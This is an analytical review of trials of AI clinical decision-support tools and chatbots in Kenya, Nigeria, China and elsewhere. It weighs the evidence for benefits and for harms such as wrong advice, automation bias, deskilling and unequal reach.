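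Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that nobody has to ask for it. Each time the officer finishes typing in one of five fields (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to the model, without the patient's name. Penda's instructions to the model include a summary of Kenyan guidelines and examples of good responses. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds:

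- Green is a tick, and means the model found no concern.
- Yellow is a bell that the officer can open or ignore.
- Red is a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before going on.

The officer makes the final decision whatever the colour. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient diagnosed with bacterial tonsillitis. A blood count showed low haemoglobin and unusually small red cells, which are signs of anaemia, but the diagnosis didn't mention anaemia. The tool pointed out the omission, and the officer added iron-deficiency anaemia.

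Much of Penda's work went into deciding when the tool should check an officer's notes and what should trigger an alert. Penda first considered checking the notes only when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back. Early versions also raised red alerts for incomplete medical histories. These alerts were reasonable, but officers would have had to change their note-taking too much to avoid them, so Penda loosened the threshold. Staff using EDAM in Cambodia had also complained that it flagged too many patients.

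### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda switched on the new version for a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to the 57 officers who had it and the 49 who did not. Their group totals add up to 39,579, so 39,849 is probably a mistake. For a random sample of 5,666 visits, 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, scored the records from 1 to 5 on history, tests, diagnosis and treatment. The doctors did not know which officers had the tool, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

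From March onwards, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). They also made 32% fewer errors in taking the history and 10% fewer in choosing tests. These are relative reductions. The researchers' figures imply that the doctors found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

In February, when officers had training but little follow-up, the tool made much less difference. Treatment errors were 4% lower, which could easily be chance. Officers left a red warning unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as the comparison group, for whom the software ran silently. Penda then appointed a staff member at each clinic to champion the tool, coached officers one by one, and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell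 to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed near 40% among the others. Coaching may not explain the whole drop, because Penda had also spent February speeding up the tool and removing false alarms. Feedback of this kind may also explain much of ePOCT+'s success in Tanzania.

Officers also seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of visits in which their first entries set off a red warning fell from 45% to 35%, with no such fall in the comparison group.

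The study's main weakness is that the doctors judged notes without meeting the patients. AI Consult asks for missing details, and by the end officers with the tool were writing about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for the others. An officer who had always asked the right questions but now wrote down more of the answers would appear to have improved. The doctors also often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of doctors rating the same visit scored between 0.22 and 0.29 on whether there was an error. When the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate the visits instead, the measured fall in treatment errors was larger, at 22%. They acknowledge that officers whose notes a language model checks all day may learn to write notes that language models rate well.

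Patients did not clearly benefit. Penda phoned them eight days after the visit, and 3.8% of those who had seen an officer with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered. Visits with the tool were also longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0, which is a problem in a clinic with a queue.

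An incidental finding was that patients who got inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%) than those who got only appropriate ones (12.3%). A patient who leaves without an unnecessary antibiotic may be dissatisfied and go to another clinic, so return visits and visits elsewhere are poor evidence of bad treatment.

The people who ran the study had a stake in the product. Ten of the 18 authors worked at Penda and seven at OpenAI. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the doctors who rated the notes, and took part in the analysis and writing. Random allocation and blind rating protect against some kinds of bias, but not against choosing an outcome on which the tool was likely to do well.

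### The randomised trial

The next study was more independent and measured what happened to patients. PATH (2025), the global health non-profit that sponsored it, hoped to show that the tool reduced missed diagnoses and unnecessary repeat visits. PATH counted only three earlier randomised trials of AI decision tools in Africa. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis. However, two authors held stock options in Penda.

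Agweyu and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics, 52 to AI Consult and 51 to the same electronic records without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. Research assistants who did not know which officers had the tool phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Six Kenyan family doctors, who also did not know the groups, then decided which of the reported problems were treatment failures. Treatment failure meant coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription, or dying.

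Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinics and officers, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the difference was not statistically significant.

### How more failures can become lower odds

Without adjustment, the odds ratio is about 1.08, slightly worse for the tool. The adjusted figure favors the tool mainly because officers with and without it were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients in the trial saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585.

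This matters if some clinics have more failures than others, for example because their patients are sicker. In the invented example below, the tool cuts the failure rate by a fifth in both clinics, but most of the patients it is used for are at the clinic where failure is more common.

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 25 of 2,500 (1.0%) | 5 of 625 (0.8%) |
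| Clinic B | 75 of 2,500 (3.0%) | 105 of 4,375 (2.4%) |
| Both clinics | 100 of 5,000 (2.0%) | 110 of 5,000 (2.2%) |

The totals match the trial's percentages, and they make a helpful tool look harmful. Agweyu and colleagues used a statistical model that allows each clinic and each officer to have a different underlying failure rate and estimates the tool's effect given those differences. The model also keeps a single busy officer with many failures from counting too much.

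The adjusted figure is the better guide, because comparing patients within a clinic is fairer than comparing them between clinics. But the whole apparent benefit comes from the adjustment and rests on fewer than 200 failures. A rough interval for the unadjusted odds ratio, ignoring the clustering of patients by officer, runs from 0.81 to 1.43 and overlaps a good deal with the adjusted interval. The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the group with the tool and 29 in the other. That is only about 1% of patients, but it adds a little more doubt because there were so few failures.

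Estimates for each of the 16 clinics favoured the tool in 14. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's result towards the average.

The same trial result can sound larger or smaller depending on the figure reported. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw rates, 2.2% and 2.0%. AI Consult may have prevented some failures, but the result is also consistent with no effect.

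### Better notes, much the same treatment

Agweyu and colleagues also asked the family doctors to review the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high (1.28 to 2.36) and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times as high (1.25 to 2.34). The notes were also more complete. These gains are statistically solid and agree with the earlier study.

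They are hard to find in what officers did for particular conditions.

| Outcome | Without the tool | With the tool | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with fever whose antibiotic treatment, or lack of it, was correct | 79 of 170 (46%) | 61 of 145 (42%) | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| Malaria drugs given without a positive test | 7 of 29 (24%) | 6 of 30 (20%) | 0.76 (0.17 to 3.43) |
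| Adults with a new diagnosis of high blood pressure | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
| Those newly diagnosed who started treatment for it | 36 of 153 (24%) | 23 of 132 (17%) | 0.68 (0.37 to 1.23) |
| Young children assessed who got a diagnosis of malnutrition | 43 of 120 (36%) | 49 of 130 (38%) | 0.91 (0.50 to 1.64) |

Chance could explain every difference in the table, and several of the groups are small. Still, if the tool greatly improved officers' decisions, some rows should clearly favour it, and most don't. The only significant difference was that officers with the tool classed fewer patients as at risk of diabetes (50% compared with 54%). The researchers suspect that the tool had identified some of these patients as already diabetic.

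Officers prescribed antibiotics to 79% of patients with a fever of 38°C or more when working without the tool and 76% when working with it. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the prescribing habit is deeply ingrained or that the group of 315 patients was too small to show a change. Antibiotic prescribing fell far more with ePOCT+, but that project concentrated on antibiotics, whereas Penda's tool offered advice on everything.

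After adjustment, antibiotic spending was 15 cents lower per patient with the tool (4 to 25 cents), while the language model cost 4 cents per patient. The model would cost Penda about $16,000 a year for its 400,000 visits. The researchers think the tool may save money overall, but they made this comparison after the trial ended, and the 4 cents doesn't include the record system, the engineers or the coaching. Those costs would be greatest for public clinics that still use paper.

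The tool no longer slowed the clinics much. The median visit took 11 minutes in both groups, though visits with the tool tended to be slightly longer. Patients, who did not see the tool, were equally satisfied.

### Red alerts and what officers did with them

The family doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts, the most serious kind. They rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a separate review, examines the tool's safety.

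Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The family doctors thought the officer's choice was justified in 28.4% of cases. Following only part of the advice may sometimes be sensible, since an alert can recommend several things and some may be unavailable or too expensive for the patient. But if the doctors are right, most departures from the advice were mistakes.

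Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public that she finds the advice helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. She described a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose who she thought had a cold. A yellow alert about his raised heart rate led her to listen to his chest, and she heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. The story shows how the tool can help, but a trial is needed to tell how often it does, because reporters rarely hear about alerts that changed nothing.

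The trial added no incentives to follow the advice, unlike the coached phase of the earlier study. Agweyu and colleagues present this as a strength because it shows how the tool performs under routine conditions. The trial did not, however, test the conditions under which the tool had worked best. A health ministry would probably install AI Consult without much coaching, so the randomised trial is the better basis for predicting the results.

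### Did the trial miss a real benefit?

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible. Bilal Mateen of PATH, the senior author, called the result "reassuring but also sobering". There are several reasons to think the trial might have missed a benefit, some stronger than others.

The researchers had planned for a 2% failure rate under usual care, and the rate was 2.0%, although the paper describes failures as rarer than expected. They were too optimistic about the tool, since they designed the trial to detect a halving of failures. If failures had fallen by 13%, as treatment errors did in the earlier study, the rate would have dropped from 2.0% to about 1.7%, and a trial of this size would probably have missed the difference. Mateen told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The researchers considered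 extending the trial and decided against it.

Penda audits its officers and gives them regular feedback, so the tool may have had less to correct than it would in an ordinary public clinic, though there was still plenty. Under usual care, the panel judged antibiotic treatment correct for fewer than half of the patients with fever, and the doctors in the earlier study found treatment errors in more than half of visits. It matters more that 98% of patients avoided a treatment failure anyway, because many common illnesses get better by themselves.

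Fourteen days of follow-up is too short to show the benefits of treating high blood pressure or diabetes, which take years to appear. But officers with the tool did not diagnose or treat more high blood pressure, so longer follow-up would have shown little benefit for that condition.

Officers in both groups worked in the same clinics and could learn from one another, and a technical error briefly gave some of the comparison group access to the tool. The trial also began in the same company four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers without the tool may have just spent eleven weeks learning from it. Any such learning or access would make the tool look less useful than it is.

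The trial used GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best models, so Agweyu and colleagues call their result a snapshot. A newer model should miss fewer problems, and the review of red alerts can't show how many GPT-4o missed. But when GPT-4o raised a red alert, its advice was usually good, and officers usually did not follow it fully. A better model would not necessarily change how officers respond. OpenAI, which has an interest in promoting better models, wrote in 2025 that model performance was "no longer the limiting factor".

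### Doctors who had seen the same patients

If a language model mostly improves what staff write down, doctors who only read the notes will overrate the model. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* with 21 community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma, at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The model was GPT-4, according to Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2026).

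Each of the 660 patients first saw a health worker, who wrote a care plan, received the model's comments and wrote a revised plan. A physician then examined and treated the patient without using either plan. Later the physician, who by then knew the patient and her test results, compared the two plans without being told which was which. Because each patient had a plan with the model's help and one without, the researchers did not randomise patients, only the order in which the physician read the plans. A software error disrupted this randomisation in the first weeks, so the physicians' ratings come from the 491 later visits.

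The health workers said the model had helped them provide better care for 95% of patients, and they changed their prescriptions for 54%. The physicians, however, saw little improvement. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans. The share was only about 1 percentage point lower for the revised plans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In about half of the cases they judged the two plans equally harmful, and in the rest they preferred the revised plan only slightly more often than the original. The revised plans left out necessary medicines slightly less often, down 2.5 percentage points from 38%, but they included more tests the physicians thought were useless.

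The researchers then gave the notes on 59 of these patients to doctors from a university and a teaching hospital who had not met the patients. These doctors found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was 16 percentage points lower in the revised plans. The physicians who had seen these 59 patients found a drop of 4 points, which could be chance. The 59 are not typical, because the researchers picked cases where the physicians saw serious harm or a large change. The important result is the gap between the two groups' judgments.

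Much of the gap concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more treatment. The outside doctors may have been right to value this more highly, since they had more training. Or the physicians may have known that the patients had come about something else and would not take the tablets. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, so it doesn't prove that reviews of notes are wrong, but it is a good reason to give less weight to the better notes at Penda, which doctors also judged without seeing the patients.

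Research staff offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, even if no one had ordered them. The results provided a check that did not depend on anyone's opinion.

- **Malaria.** After the model's comments, health workers dropped 30 tests that would have been negative and one that was positive. The model had advised making sure that the test was positive before treating. The health worker removed the test and kept the drug.
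- **Anaemia.** Health workers added 27 tests, of which one was positive, although about 11% of the patients in the wider screening had anaemia.
- **Urinary infection.** They added 15 tests, of which one was positive.

The share of patients who would have received the wrong treatment for these conditions hardly changed. The study took place in the dry season, when malaria is rare, so the model had little chance to help with it.

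Abaluck and colleagues also found that the model made nearly four suggestions per patient, despite instructions to be brief. About 53% of the suggestions would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have taken it further away, and the rest would have done neither. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those they followed brought the plan closer, compared with the 53% expected if they had picked at random. They could therefore barely tell good advice from bad, although many developers rely on clinicians to do so.

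Part of the problem was missing information. When the researchers gave the model the physician's description of the patient instead of the health worker's, its advice on tests improved. But it still made more than one suggestion per patient that led away from the physician's plan. Rule-based tools have a similar problem when a nurse guesses a child's breathing rate, since neither kind of tool can examine the patient.

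The result is only limited evidence about AI Consult, because the health workers knew that their plans would not be used, and they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician. The physician's decisions were also the standard for comparison, so some of the suggestions counted as unhelpful may have been good.

### Chatbots for patients

In China, researchers have tested language models that talk to patients directly. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, *Nature Health*, 2026) randomised people from 11 provinces to use a medical chatbot with or without first watching short training videos on how to use it. Of the 2,113 people in the analysis, 59% lived in rural areas. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper version of the model Penda used.

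The main outcome was how well people understood their own health needs, as judged from their conversations with the chatbot. The average score was 2.95 for people who had watched the videos and 2.34 for those who had not. Both groups had the chatbot, so this clear gain came from the videos. The researchers had also wanted a usual-care group but dropped it because doctors were scarce and reluctant to have their consultations recorded. People who had watched the videos also wrote longer messages, so their scores may partly reflect practice in talking to the chatbot. The trial did not measure whether anyone's health improved.

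The study is more informative about who can use such a tool. In an early test in the mountains of Sichuan and Chongqing, the network was so poor that only 4 of 10 people completed a consultation. The team then added offline functions and adapted the chatbot to weak connections, and network problems caused only 31 people to drop out of the main trial. Rural participants still gained less than urban participants from the videos.

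Several of the same researchers published a second trial on the same day in *Nature Medicine*, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested a chatbot for patients moving from primary care to a specialist. Referral is a promising use for such a tool, given how many of the sickest children in the TIMCI trial never reached a hospital, though a chatbot can't pay for travel. *Preliminary Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Osteoporosis Self-Management Education* (Huang, Xin and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with traditional health education for osteoporosis patients at a Chinese hospital. Like the early mobile health pilots, this trial explored whether the approach was feasible.

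## What harms have appeared, and who is left out?

Researchers designed nearly all of these trials to find benefits, so they provide less evidence about harm. The most direct warning comes from the TIMCI trial, whose researchers expected severe complications to fall.

### More complications with an oximeter

Beynon and colleagues counted 143 severe complications among 56,968 children aged two months to five years at clinics with pulse oximeters (0.25%), and 77 among 54,318 under usual care (0.14%). That is about one extra complication for every 900 children. After adjustment the difference was 0.1 percentage points (interval 0.0 to 0.2), which was barely statistically significant. The rate was also higher at the Tanzanian clinics that had both the oximeter and the decision-support tool, but chance could explain this. The excess came mainly from children who went into hospital without a referral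 from the clinic, rather than from deaths.

The researchers suggest three ways in which the devices could have done harm. One is that a child with severe pneumonia could get less medicine if a nurse with an oximeter recognises how ill she is. The nurse would give her a single dose and refer her to hospital, and if the family went home instead, she would have had only that dose. A nurse who missed the severity would have given her a full course of tablets. This is plausible because staff with the devices referred more children, and most referred families never reached a hospital.

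A normal reading could also have reassured staff falsely. IMCI tells them to refer a child with a danger sign whatever her oxygen level, but they may not. In a study in Malawi that Beynon and colleagues cite, staff referred 84% of children who had both low oxygen and other signs of severe illness, and only 42% of those with the other signs alone. The trial's figures give this explanation limited support. In the Indian clinics with oximeters, 51 of 69 children with a complication had a normal reading, but so did about 99% of all the children measured there. In Tanzania, 97 of 154 had no recorded reading, so a normal one probably reassured nobody. (These counts exceed the main result, perhaps because they cover a longer follow-up.)

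Third, the device may have taken time away from the rest of the examination or slowed the whole clinic. Beynon and colleagues think this is unlikely, based on other studies and their own early analyses.

The excess complications may also result from how the researchers counted them. If a nurse advised going to hospital, the mother refused, and the nurse wrote nothing down, a later admission counted as "without referral" and therefore as a complication. Staff with the devices advised hospital more often, so this error would have been more common in their clinics. The clinics with devices may also have had sicker children, by chance or because parents sought out the new equipment. In Tanzania, 7.9% of children at the oximeter clinics had already been to another health facility, compared with 4.5% under usual care. In India, however, the oximeter clinics had more complications even though parents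 reported a danger sign in 1.4% of children there, compared with 4.1% under usual care.

In the other half of the TIMCI project, Langet and colleagues found that severe complications in Kenya and Senegal stayed at about 0.1% after the oximeters and decision-support tool arrived. However, they had follow-up results for only 70% of children, and the children seen before the tools arrived had been sicker, which could hide a small harm. In Rwanda, there were more hospital admissions with the ePOCT+ tablet tool, but in Tanzania outcomes were similar with and without it.

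The excess is small and barely statistically significant, and incomplete records could account for much of it, so it does not justify predicting that oximeters harm children. It is still a good reason for clinics to phone families referred with a single dose of medicine. These calls cost little and would help whichever explanation is right.

### When the AI's advice was wrong

AI Consult has had the most thorough safety review of any language-model tool in a poorer country. The review covers the first version, which officers had to open by pressing a button. Agweyu and colleagues took a random sample of visits from July to September 2024 in which officers had asked for the tool's most detailed advice, and a panel of Kenyan doctors judged 1,469 of them.

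The model invented or misread something in 50 visits (3.4%). Some of these errors came from local shorthand. It read "FGC", which Kenyan officers write for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, which is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

The doctors found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), 37 of which they rated a major concern. Nearly half of the harmful recommendations involved an unsuitable medicine, and about a third left out a serious possible diagnosis. Officers appear to have followed the harmful advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, and to have ignored it in 48.

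Penda's quality team then checked follow-up records and incident reports and found no patient who had been harmed. This is only weak reassurance, because a patient who got worse and went elsewhere might not appear in Penda's records. Even if the team had traced all 67 patients whose officers followed harmful advice, finding no injuries would be compatible with a true injury rate of up to about 4.5%.

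Officers seemed to follow bad advice more readily than good. They at least partly followed 58% of the harmful recommendations, but when their own notes contained a risk, they reduced it in only 22% of cases. Part of this gap may come from how responses were counted. When the researchers re-examined the major concerns, most were omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already entered. In such cases, an officer who changed nothing counted as having followed harmful advice, whereas following good advice usually meant changing the plan. The tool led to no changes in 62% of visits, so officers' tendency to leave their plans unchanged would by itself produce some of the difference.

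The officers made mistakes without the tool too. Their notes raised a safety concern in 547 visits (37%) before they consulted it. For every 1,000 visits, the tool led officers to reduce a risk in about 80, while its harmful advice ended up in the final notes in about 46. That is a net gain if the two kinds of case are equally serious, which the review did not establish.

These counts depend heavily on the reviewers' judgement. Most records had only one reviewer, and one doctor raised 10 of the 37 major concerns. Penda recruited the panel and employed some of the researchers. The reviewers also saw only the notes, and Abaluck and colleagues warn that notes omit whatever the clinician missed or chose not to write down.

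The later randomised trial of AI Consult's second version found no sign of serious harm, but it could have missed some. Agweyu and colleagues recorded 27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. The odds of death or admission were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 70% lower to 94% higher, so the trial cannot rule out a near doubling. Its review of 1,000 red alerts covered only visits in which the model had raised an alarm. The review would therefore miss any visit in which the model showed a green tick beside a dangerous plan, which may reassure the officer as much as a normal oxygen reading reassures a nurse.

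### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* reports a randomised trial that tested for it among doctors in Pakistan.

Researchers gave 44 doctors 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Doctors offered correct advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered the flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points (8 to 20). About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

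If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, it was about 28 points on each. The trial therefore shows that a wrong answer does serious damage, but it exaggerates how often wrong answers occur. At Penda, the advice was harmful in about 8% of the reviewed visits, whereas it was flawed in half the trial's cases. At Penda's rate, the same loss per flawed case would average about 2 points across all cases, and a tool that is usually right could more than make up for that. The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better without it.

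Over-reliance also seems reducible. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained doctors took a similar test with a newer model, which again gave three flawed answers. Half also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard tests, and a traffic-light signal for each answer based on ratings by three other AI models. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (1.4 to 13.9). But these were written cases with no patients waiting, whereas health workers in Cambodian clinics ignored most of their tablets' advice to refer patients.

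### Losing skills

Staff who rely on a tool for years may do worse without it, which matters especially where services close when a grant ends or a supplier fails. But the best-known measurement of this comes from a rich country, Poland, where software marks possible bowel growths on the screen during colonoscopies.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI, some before their centres introduced it and some after. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Chance would not easily produce a fall this large, but this was a before-and-after study covering only six months in total. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the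 number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the software arrived, so the heavier workload may explain the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they had the software and 27.2% after it was taken away. The seven inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had it, but once it was gone, their adjusted results were no better or worse than at the start. The result for inexperienced doctors is uncertain because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

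Nobody has run this kind of test on clinical officers or village health workers. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on AI could erode their skills too. The little evidence from Penda suggests the opposite, since officers' first entries set off fewer red warnings as the weeks passed. But those officers still had the tool and knew it was checking them. To detect deskilling, Penda would have to switch the tool off for some officers and compare their work with their work before they had it.

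### Longer visits

AI Consult added 3.4 minutes to the median visit in its first study and almost nothing in the randomised trial. For a clinician who sees 20 patients a day, an extra 3.4 minutes per visit would add more than an hour of work. A health ministry installing a new tool should expect delays like those in the first study during the first months.

Clinics can also move tasks out of the consultation. Kenyan clinics in the TIMCI project aimed to measure every sick child's blood oxygen, so staff could do it at registration. They recorded a reading for 83% of eligible older children. In Senegal, where staff had to decide which children qualified, the figure was 45%, though a strike there also disrupted care.

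### Who the tools don't reach

Tools that work through patients' own phones reach fewer women than men. *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026), from the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, reports that women in low- and middle-income countries are 12% less likely than men to use mobile internet. The gap is 26% in sub-Saharan Africa and 25% in South Asia, and tends to be two to three times as wide in rural areas as in urban ones. The gap in owning any phone is only 7%, according to GSMA's *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026), so recorded calls such as India's Kilkari can reach many women whom an internet-based chatbot would miss. The main reported obstacles to getting online are the price of handsets and a lack of literacy and digital skills, which a better language model will only partly overcome.

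A tablet or AI system in a clinic avoids this problem because the patient needs no phone. But the evidence still largely leaves out patients without phones. The AI Consult trial excluded anyone researchers could not contact afterwards, and the Kilkari trial enrolled only women with access to a phone. The evidence also includes few older people. Only 136 of the 9,347 patients in the AI Consult analysis were over 55, although older patients are more likely to have several diseases at once and take several medicines.

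Language is another barrier, and nobody has measured its effect well. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda because existing tests of language models often don't reflect such work. Answering a test question is easier than following a worried mother's account in a local language and turning it into notes. The misreading of "FGC" shows that a model can misread even English when the abbreviations are local. Agweyu and colleagues report that the unsuitable advice at Penda was often to use tests or medicines that the clinics did not have, and that officers trusted the tool less after seeing such advice.

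The poorest clinics are missing from most trials. TIMCI accepted only clinics with at least some electricity and with oxygen on site or at their referral hospital. It excluded clinics that the research team could not reach or that saw fewer than 20 sick children a month. AI Consult ran in private city clinics with laboratories, imaging, reliable supplies and electronic records. Agweyu and colleagues think the tool might help more where care is worse, because there is more to correct. That is possible, but those clinics are also the least able to act on advice, and TIMCI suggests that this may well outweigh the greater room for improvement. Small clinics also cost more to equip per child, as Horton and colleagues found in Senegal.

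### When an average hides losses

A tool that reaches everyone can still help some people and harm others. The clearest example is a trial of business advice. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, some of whom were randomly chosen to receive an assistant built on GPT-4. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no clear average effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

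Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they seem to have differed in which advice they carried out. If half the owners lost 10% and half gained 15%, the average would be a gain of 2.5%, and the tool could easily appear to do almost nothing.

Health workers in Kano, Nigeria, were barely better than chance at picking out a language model's good suggestions. The AI Consult trial found no difference in effects by patients' age or sex or by the time of the visit, but those comparisons would not reveal whether the weakest officers got worse while the best improved.

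Weaker staff do not always lose out. In Norway, only the inexperienced doctors gained from the colonoscopy software. That software points to a spot on a screen and the doctor can look again, whereas a business assistant offers many suggestions and the owner must choose among them. Tools that require more judgement may favour people who already have good judgement. This is a guess from two very different settings, but health researchers could test it cheaply by measuring staff skill before a trial and reporting results separately for the weakest and strongest staff.

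### Which harms have the best evidence

Ranked from the strongest evidence to the weakest:

1. **Unequal reach.** Surveys measure the gap in phone use directly, and trial rules show which clinics and patients researchers left out. How much this widens differences in health is unknown.
2. **Following wrong advice.** A randomised trial found a large effect on written cases, and Kenyan officers acted on harmful advice in real visits. Nobody has yet traced an injury to it.
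3. **Longer visits.** A large randomised comparison measured the delay, but it nearly vanished in the next trial, so it depends on the design of the tool.
4. **Losses among weaker users.** One randomised trial supports this, but it concerned businesses, and its estimates come from subgroups.
5. **Extra complications with oximeters.** This is the only harm on the list that researchers measured in patients' health in a randomised trial, but incomplete referral records could account for much of it.
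6. **Loss of skill.** Two studies disagree, both come from rich countries, and neither involved the kind of health worker who uses these tools.

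## Is present-day AI different enough to break the comparison?

A forecast based on past cases needs a reference class, the set of cases similar enough to count. Mobile health tools are the natural reference class for AI in poorer countries, but many people who build or fund AI systems think this choice is a mistake, because language models can do things that no tablet could do in 2015.

### What the optimists expect

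Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, makes the most ambitious case in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. It is about "powerful AI", by which he means systems that outdo the best human experts in most fields. He guesses that perhaps half of its health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of its arrival. Centrally run campaigns wiped out smallpox and have nearly wiped out polio, and he expects AI to plan such campaigns and move supplies better than people do. Some inventions would also make delivery much easier, such as a one-dose malaria vaccine, which would take a single visit instead of treatment every time someone catches the disease.

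Trials of mobile health tools are a poor guide to a one-dose malaria vaccine, and the history of earlier vaccines would be a better one. Amodei is more cautious about anything that depends on institutions. He mentions corruption, weak government and patients who distrust effective treatments, and says that "success is not guaranteed". He also notes, correctly, that mobile phones spread quickly through sub-Saharan Africa without help from philanthropists. However, the health services built on those phones mostly did not spread.

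The case for AI in the clinic is more modest. Agweyu and colleagues argue that much of Africa relies on briefly trained staff who seldom get mentoring, and that a language model could give them specialist-level advice while the patient is still in the room. Bill Gates, whose foundation pays for much of this work, warns in allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026) that health inequalities will deepen if AI reaches Africa only after richer countries have benefited from it.

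OpenAI calls the problem a "model-implementation gap", the distance between what models can do and how people use them. The term is optimistic, but using it means accepting much of the sceptics' argument. If implementation is the bottleneck, the obvious place to look for evidence is the record of earlier attempts at it.

### What the sceptics expect

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the general case for the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI methods can be invented quickly, but that AI spreads only as fast as people and organisations change. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, because their owners first had to rearrange the work around them. Rapid progress in the models since 2025 does not refute this, because the argument is about how fast AI spreads.

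Others expect a second wave of pilot projects that go no further. Fairless, in an essay on AI in development, cites a Community Health Impact Coalition survey of charity-run community health worker programmes. About 60% used an AI tool, but only one of 28 reported meaningful integration with the public health system. A later update documented 44 programmes. Few had been rigorously evaluated, and it was often hard to find out which model a tool ran on.

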